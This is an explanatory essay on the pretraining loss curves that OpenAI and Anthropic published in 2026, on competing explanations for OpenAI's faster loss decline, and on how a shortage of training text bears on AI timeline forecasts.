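On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a chart of the company's pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use this measure to compare models and to set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing it gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each correct token in a test text. The chart's label, log-perplexity, is another name for this loss.

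The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest model, which is still internal. The ratio is uncertain because the fit includes so few models after February 2026. METR's range is roughly 4 to 10, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese press report.

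The same report lists some of OpenAI's loss values: 0.904 for GPT-4o (2024), 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), and 0.732 for the internal model. Astra's perplexity is 13% lower than GPT-4o's.

The Chinchilla law does not predict such an acceleration from steady growth in compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the part of the loss that training can still remove shrinks by about a fifth each year, so the loss falls by less each year. Either something other than steady scaling changed in 2026, or the measurements are misleading.

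On December 4, Anthropic responded to Pachocki by publishing its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The two companies use different test data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The values below come from 机器之心.

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss |
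|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss fell at about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and at about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the November model. Its progress also sped up in 2026, but only about twofold, and that figure rests on seven months of data. OpenAI's sevenfold jump seems to partly reflect its own history.

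### Competing explanations for the faster decline

One explanation, which the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues for in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. The break in METR's chart coincides with a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI then had far more compute than its earlier runs had used, and could scale up several times in quick succession. The five or six months from Spud to GPT-6.2 would be enough time for this, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. gw presents this as the default hypothesis, which other explanations should have to beat, and doesn't claim to have proved it.

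OpenAI's record before the break fits this account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored barely better on this measure than GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger. Under the Chinchilla law, if a developer kept its training compute constant for two years while the amount it could afford grew 16-fold, and then used all of it, the reducible loss would fall by 38% in a single step. The later fall shows that OpenAI was not held back by a permanent limit on text, although the flat stretch in 2025 could have looked like a data wall.

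Late scaling explains Anthropic's curve less well. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and considers total training compute a much poorer guide to a model's ability than its loss. McCandlish's upper bound on compute partly supports this, since it shows that Anthropic reached a low loss without enormous runs. But it doesn't show how much compute the earlier Claude models used, so growth in compute could still account for part of the improvement. OpenAI's chart has the same gap, and Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training compute instead of dates.

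Better training text could also lower the loss, and "algorithmic progress" often includes it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better text from that of better training recipes. They took a public recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed test text would not have been a fair measure for models trained on such different text. Newer text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were largely independent.

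A compute-optimal run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, and even the oldest collection, from 2019, has 9 billion, enough to avoid repetition. Most of the gain must therefore have come from better text. Patel and Han warn that the result may not hold for large models, which have more capacity to absorb poor text. They also think better recipes helped mainly by making large runs possible, which a small experiment cannot measure.

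OpenAI used its own codebase as test data, so a model trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, would do better on the test without necessarily predicting other text better. Anthropic's curve was measured on different data, so this effect is less likely to explain the whole acceleration.

Finally, the shape of OpenAI's curve could be partly an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern and that OpenAI admits its test set is small, but the blog's author doubts that an artefact explains the curve. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer fits more text into each token, the loss per token rises even when the model predicts the text equally well. Without a correction, this would hide some of the progress made before 2025 and make the later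 acceleration look larger, but it couldn't produce the fall in 2026, two years after the change.

The training procedure can shift the measured loss too. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include how a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of a run and the use of additional training objectives. He says a developer could use these to make its loss look worse, with little sacrifice, if regulators or rivals set a limit on loss. The same choices could also unintentionally distort a comparison between models.

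### Why the curves do not reveal repetition

Many combinations of model size, unique text and epochs lead to the same loss. Under the effective-data formula, four epochs over 10 trillion unique tokens reduce loss about as much as one epoch over 37 trillion. Two models of equal size trained this way would appear at about the same height on OpenAI's chart, even though one used almost four times as much unique text. A larger model or a better recipe could also compensate for having less unique text. To infer repetition from loss, an outsider would need at least the model's size, its training token count and the loss that the same recipe reaches on fresh text.

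Heavy repetition widens the gap between a model's loss on its training text and its loss on unseen text, because a model that has begun to memorise its training text predicts that text much better. OpenAI's chart shows only the loss on unseen code. The falling curve is evidence that pretraining was still improving in 2026, but it is equally consistent with the developer having plenty of fresh text or having learned to train well on the same text several times.

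## The data wall in arguments about AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as that of human experts in most kinds of work. Many timelines extend the past growth of pretraining, so a shortage of text is a reason to expect later dates. The full argument has five steps:

1. Developers have trained on nearly all suitable unique text.
2. Training on the same text again adds little.
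3. Nothing else can take the place of human-written text.
4. Pretraining therefore slows down.
5. AI progress therefore slows down.

Even the people best known for warning about the data wall do not accept every step.

### Claims that the text is running out

In a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that pretraining "will unquestionably end". According to CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he argued that computing power keeps growing while the supply of data does not, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the field had hit "peak data". This is a weaker claim than saying developers have used all the data, since a supply that has stopped growing can still last for years. Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* reports that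 he thought the field might discover other methods, so he was not predicting an end to AI progress.

A month later, Elon Musk went further and said that AI models had already run out of human-made data and were learning from AI-generated material instead, according to Fortune (2025). His claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of suitable unique text, which is more than twice the largest token count that developers disclosed in 2025.

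*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, forecasts very fast AI progress up to 2027. Aschenbrenner noted that Llama 3 had trained on over 15 trillion tokens, and that Common Crawl holds more than 100 trillion but only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. He concluded that Llama 3 was already using "basically all the data", although 15 trillion is only half of 30 trillion. Common Crawl also covers only part of the web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Common Crawl holds 130 trillion tokens, about a quarter of their estimate for the indexed web.

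Aschenbrenner allows that repetition helps "somewhat", but writes that after 16 epochs returns "diminish extremely fast to nil". The 16-epoch figure comes from Muennighoff and colleagues, but "to nil" overstates their result. By their formula, the sixteenth epoch is still worth 0.38 of a fresh one. Aschenbrenner also doesn't calculate the value of the first 16 epochs. By the same formula, 16 epochs over his 30 trillion tokens are worth about 315 trillion fresh tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, that is enough for a run of 3 × 10^28 FLOP, about 110 times as much compute as a single pass supports. Overfitting would reduce this multiple, but even a much smaller one would matter to a forecast that ends in 2027.

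### How many years repetition buys

Training for four epochs takes four times the compute of one epoch if the model stays the same size. If the model grows in proportion to the training tokens, following the Chinchilla rule, it also becomes four times larger, and the run takes 16 times the compute. With compute growing fourfold a year, four epochs can therefore use one year of growth if the model's size is fixed and two years if it grows with the tokens.

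| Epochs | Years of growth absorbed, fixed model | Years of growth absorbed, growing model | Growing model, repeats discounted by the 2023 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Fourfold annual growth is still a reasonable assumption for the next two years. In *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov estimates the compute of the largest pretraining runs from developers' chips and power supply. He expects these runs to grow from 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10^28 in 2028, or 3.9-fold a year. From 2028 to 2031 he expects growth of only about 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate training for four epochs would be enough to cover three and a half years of growth.

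Growth in compute might slow even more. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, argued that spending on training systems could not keep rising at its current pace beyond about 2029 without a huge commercial success. Compute would then grow only as fast as chips become cheaper, at about 1.4-fold a year, and training on the same text for up to four epochs would meet the growing demand for eight years. Since slower growth in compute also slows growth in demand for text, a timeline that assumes both a sharp slowdown in compute and an imminent shortage of text counts some of the same delay twice.

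Overfitting shortens these gains, most of all where repetition seems to add the most time. In the law of Lovelace and colleagues, the overfitting penalty is proportional to R·N/U, where R is the number of extra epochs, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. A model of the Chinchilla size for one pass has one parameter for every 20 unique tokens, so four epochs, three of them extra, give a value of 3/20, or 0.15. A model four times larger gives 0.6. The two-year gain in the table therefore comes with four times the overfitting penalty of the one-year gain.

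Chai and Xiong's measurements imply that five epochs near the compute-optimal ratio work about as well as one pass over three times as much fresh text. If the model grows with the number of training tokens, five epochs use 25 times the compute of one, or 2.3 years of growth, but the result is only as good as a run on fresh text with nine times the compute, or 1.6 years of growth. A well-regularized run may lose less to repetition.

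### Nesov's estimates for mixture-of-experts models

Nesov's calculations became more pessimistic about the supply of text as he considered newer models. In *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* (2024), he assumed that 100 trillion useful tokens could be repeated 20 times, which would support a run of 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. With the chips due in 2025, the training system would have cost about $800 billion, so money seemed likely to run out before text did. But the calculation counts all 2,000 trillion tokens as if they were fresh, while under the 2023 formula, 20 epochs are worth less than 12 times as much fresh text as a single epoch.

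Nesov's 2025 post added the effect of mixtures of experts. Citing experiments from January 2025, he wrote that a model using one in eight of its parameters for each token needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one using one in 32 needs about six times as many. He multiplied the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta had measured for Llama 3 by these factors to get 120 and 240. At 240, a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP needs 1,400 trillion tokens, compared with 410 trillion under the original Chinchilla rule. Nesov thought that repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times to reach 1,400 trillion would probably not work well.

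A commenter on that post also worried that another pass over a very large collection might add less than another pass over a small one, because very large collections already contain many explanations of the same facts in different words. The experiments of Yan and colleagues suggest the opposite, since larger datasets tolerated more repetition.

In his 2026 post, Nesov assumed 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. For runs that need more, he split the shortfall equally between extra epochs and a larger model. For example, a run that needs four times the available tokens would use two epochs and a model twice its ideal size.

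| Year | Compute, FLOP | Tokens needed, trillions | Epochs over 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 160 | 1 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 350 | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 900 | 2.1 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10^28 | 1,800 | 2.9 |
| 2030 | 1 × 10^29 | 2,000 | 3.1 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 3,000 | 3.9 |

On these numbers, the shortage begins in 2027, but training doesn't require more than four epochs until after 2031. According to an estimate in a reply below the post, the 2028 model might have 20 times the effective compute of the 2026 one, compared with 30 times if text were plentiful, so the shortage would noticeably slow growth but come nowhere near stopping it.

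The forecast depends heavily on its assumptions. If only the 100 trillion tokens of text were useful, the same rule would require about 5.5 epochs in 2031. Nesov's models are also larger than ideal for their data, which worsens overfitting, and mixtures of experts are especially prone to it. But Nesov's compute figures may be too high. Anthropic's upper bound of 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models is a thirteenth of the figure in the table. If the largest runs are that small and grow fourfold a year, the shortage would begin almost two years later.

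### Larger models on a fixed stock of text

Developers who have used all the text and gained what they can from repeating it can still enlarge their models, which Epoch AI calls "undertraining". Using the Chinchilla law with the training set held at 300 trillion tokens, Epoch AI found that larger models could deliver the equivalent of up to two further orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before progress levelled off.

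The plateau follows from the formula for the loss. With the amount of data D fixed, increasing the model size N shrinks the term A/N^α but leaves B/D^β unchanged. In a compute-optimal run with equal exponents, the two terms are the same size, so even an infinitely large model could remove only half of the loss that training can still reduce. With both exponents at 0.35, a developer with unlimited text would need about 50 times the compute for the same reduction, which is close to Epoch AI's figure.

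The returns decline well before that limit. A compute-optimal model for 300 trillion tokens has 15 trillion parameters and takes 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP to train. A model ten times larger takes ten times the compute but is only as good as one trained with 6.4 times the compute and ample text. For a model a hundred times larger, the equivalent is 19 times the compute, and for one a thousand times larger, it is 32 times. If compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would increase a hundredfold in the first 3.3 years after the wall, yielding roughly 2.1 years' worth of normal pretraining progress.

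Epoch AI's model is optimistic because it has no term for overfitting. The 300 trillion tokens already include the benefit of repetition. If about 100 trillion tokens are unique, a model a hundred times larger than the compute-optimal one would have 15 parameters per unique token, about twice the ratio at which Kim and colleagues needed very strong weight decay.

### Substitutes for human text

Most AI researchers who have commented on the data wall expect developers to find a way around it. Villalobos and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated in a 2023 interview that there was a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt scaling. In the August 2023 podcast interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that, viewed naively, "we're not that far from running out of data". But he guessed that this "will not be a blocker", because there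 are many sources of data and ways to generate more. He declined to go into details.

Such statements from company leaders are weak evidence by themselves because, as the LessWrong post *The Data Wall is Important* points out, investors and customers would favour whichever company seemed most confident of getting past the wall. The post also criticises forecasters who extend a straight line when one of the inputs behind it is running out. So far, however, events have matched Amodei's guess, since Anthropic's pretraining loss was still falling in November 2026.

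Aschenbrenner offers a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on trust. A language model in pretraining skims a mathematics textbook once, whereas a student reads a few pages, thinks about them, discusses them and attempts the exercises. Rereading the book many times might lead only to memorisation. He therefore expects synthetic text and reinforcement learning, which let a model work through material, to bring larger gains than more epochs. He compares this to AlphaGo, which first imitated human Go games and then surpassed human players by playing against itself. Still, he sees "a very real chance" that progress will stall, and he expects some companies to get stuck while others break through.

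Moonshot AI tested part of this idea in 2025 while developing Kimi K2. It trained an early version of the model on encyclopedia text in three ways and then asked it short factual questions. The model answered about 24% correctly after ten epochs on the original text, 27% after ten epochs on a single rewritten version, and 29% after one epoch on each of ten rewritten versions. On this test, which measured only factual recall, rewriting worked better than repeating the original text, but most of the gain came from the first rewrite.

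Kim and colleagues' ensembling experiment is a stricter test of whether synthetic text can help without adding outside knowledge. Their ensemble was trained on no text beyond the baseline's, yet a single model trained partly on the ensemble's output kept most of the ensemble's gain. Generated text can therefore help a model learn more from a fixed stock of text. Neither experiment shows how well this would work with trillions of tokens.

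In 2024, Epoch AI considered synthetic text reliable only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, but still expected developers to overcome the data shortage through synthetic text, other kinds of data or more efficient learning. Leading companies were spending far more on compute than on data, and Epoch AI expected that to reverse if data became the bottleneck. The argument about incentives is plausible, but it doesn't identify a method that will work.

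### From slower pretraining to slower AI progress

OpenAI's record is the clearest evidence against the last step of the argument, because for at least two years AI progress did not depend on rapid progress in pretraining. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell only slowly until February 2026, while its models improved greatly in mathematics and programming. Much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, which needs tasks with checkable answers rather than more web text.

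A limit on pretraining could eventually limit reinforcement learning too. In 2025 Nesov cited an experiment that gave models many attempts at each problem. The models with reinforcement learning did better when they had few attempts, but the original pretrained models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggested that reinforcement learning mostly made the pretrained models' existing abilities more reliable. But developers had so far published results from only modest amounts of reinforcement learning, and Nesov left open the possibility that more compute would create new abilities.

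A slowdown might also take time to become visible. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests that AI progress would slow perhaps two to three years after growth in compute does. It also suggests that progress may slow once reinforcement learning uses most of the available compute, which would remove the easiest way to compensate for weaker pretraining.

AI progress depends on the quality of training text as well as the amount. In small-scale experiments by Patel and Han, better text improved efficiency by about 1.5-fold a year and better training recipes by 1.24-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that better data may account for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress.

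Most of the text collections Patel and Han compared are selections from the same Common Crawl, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve the selection from a fixed stock. A data limit could therefore slow efficiency gains as well as the growth of training sets. Forecasters who project compute and algorithmic progress separately would miss this if they treated algorithms as independent of data. However, Patel and Han see no particular reason to expect such a stall, and they did not test synthetic text.

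*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, another LessWrong post, does accept the final step, predicting that progress will be slower than people expect once data runs out between 2028 and 2031 and further growth requires new chip factories, unless AI has matched human abilities by then. Because both limits arrive together in this forecast, a slowdown in those years would not by itself show how much the shortage of text contributed.

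A related dispute is about the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and so produce better AI systems. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that current methods of improving data rely on human expertise, which will no longer be enough once AI surpasses it. AI systems would then have to produce better data than any that exists now. Forethought expects this to slow the feedback loop but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality and models can improve their answers by thinking for longer.
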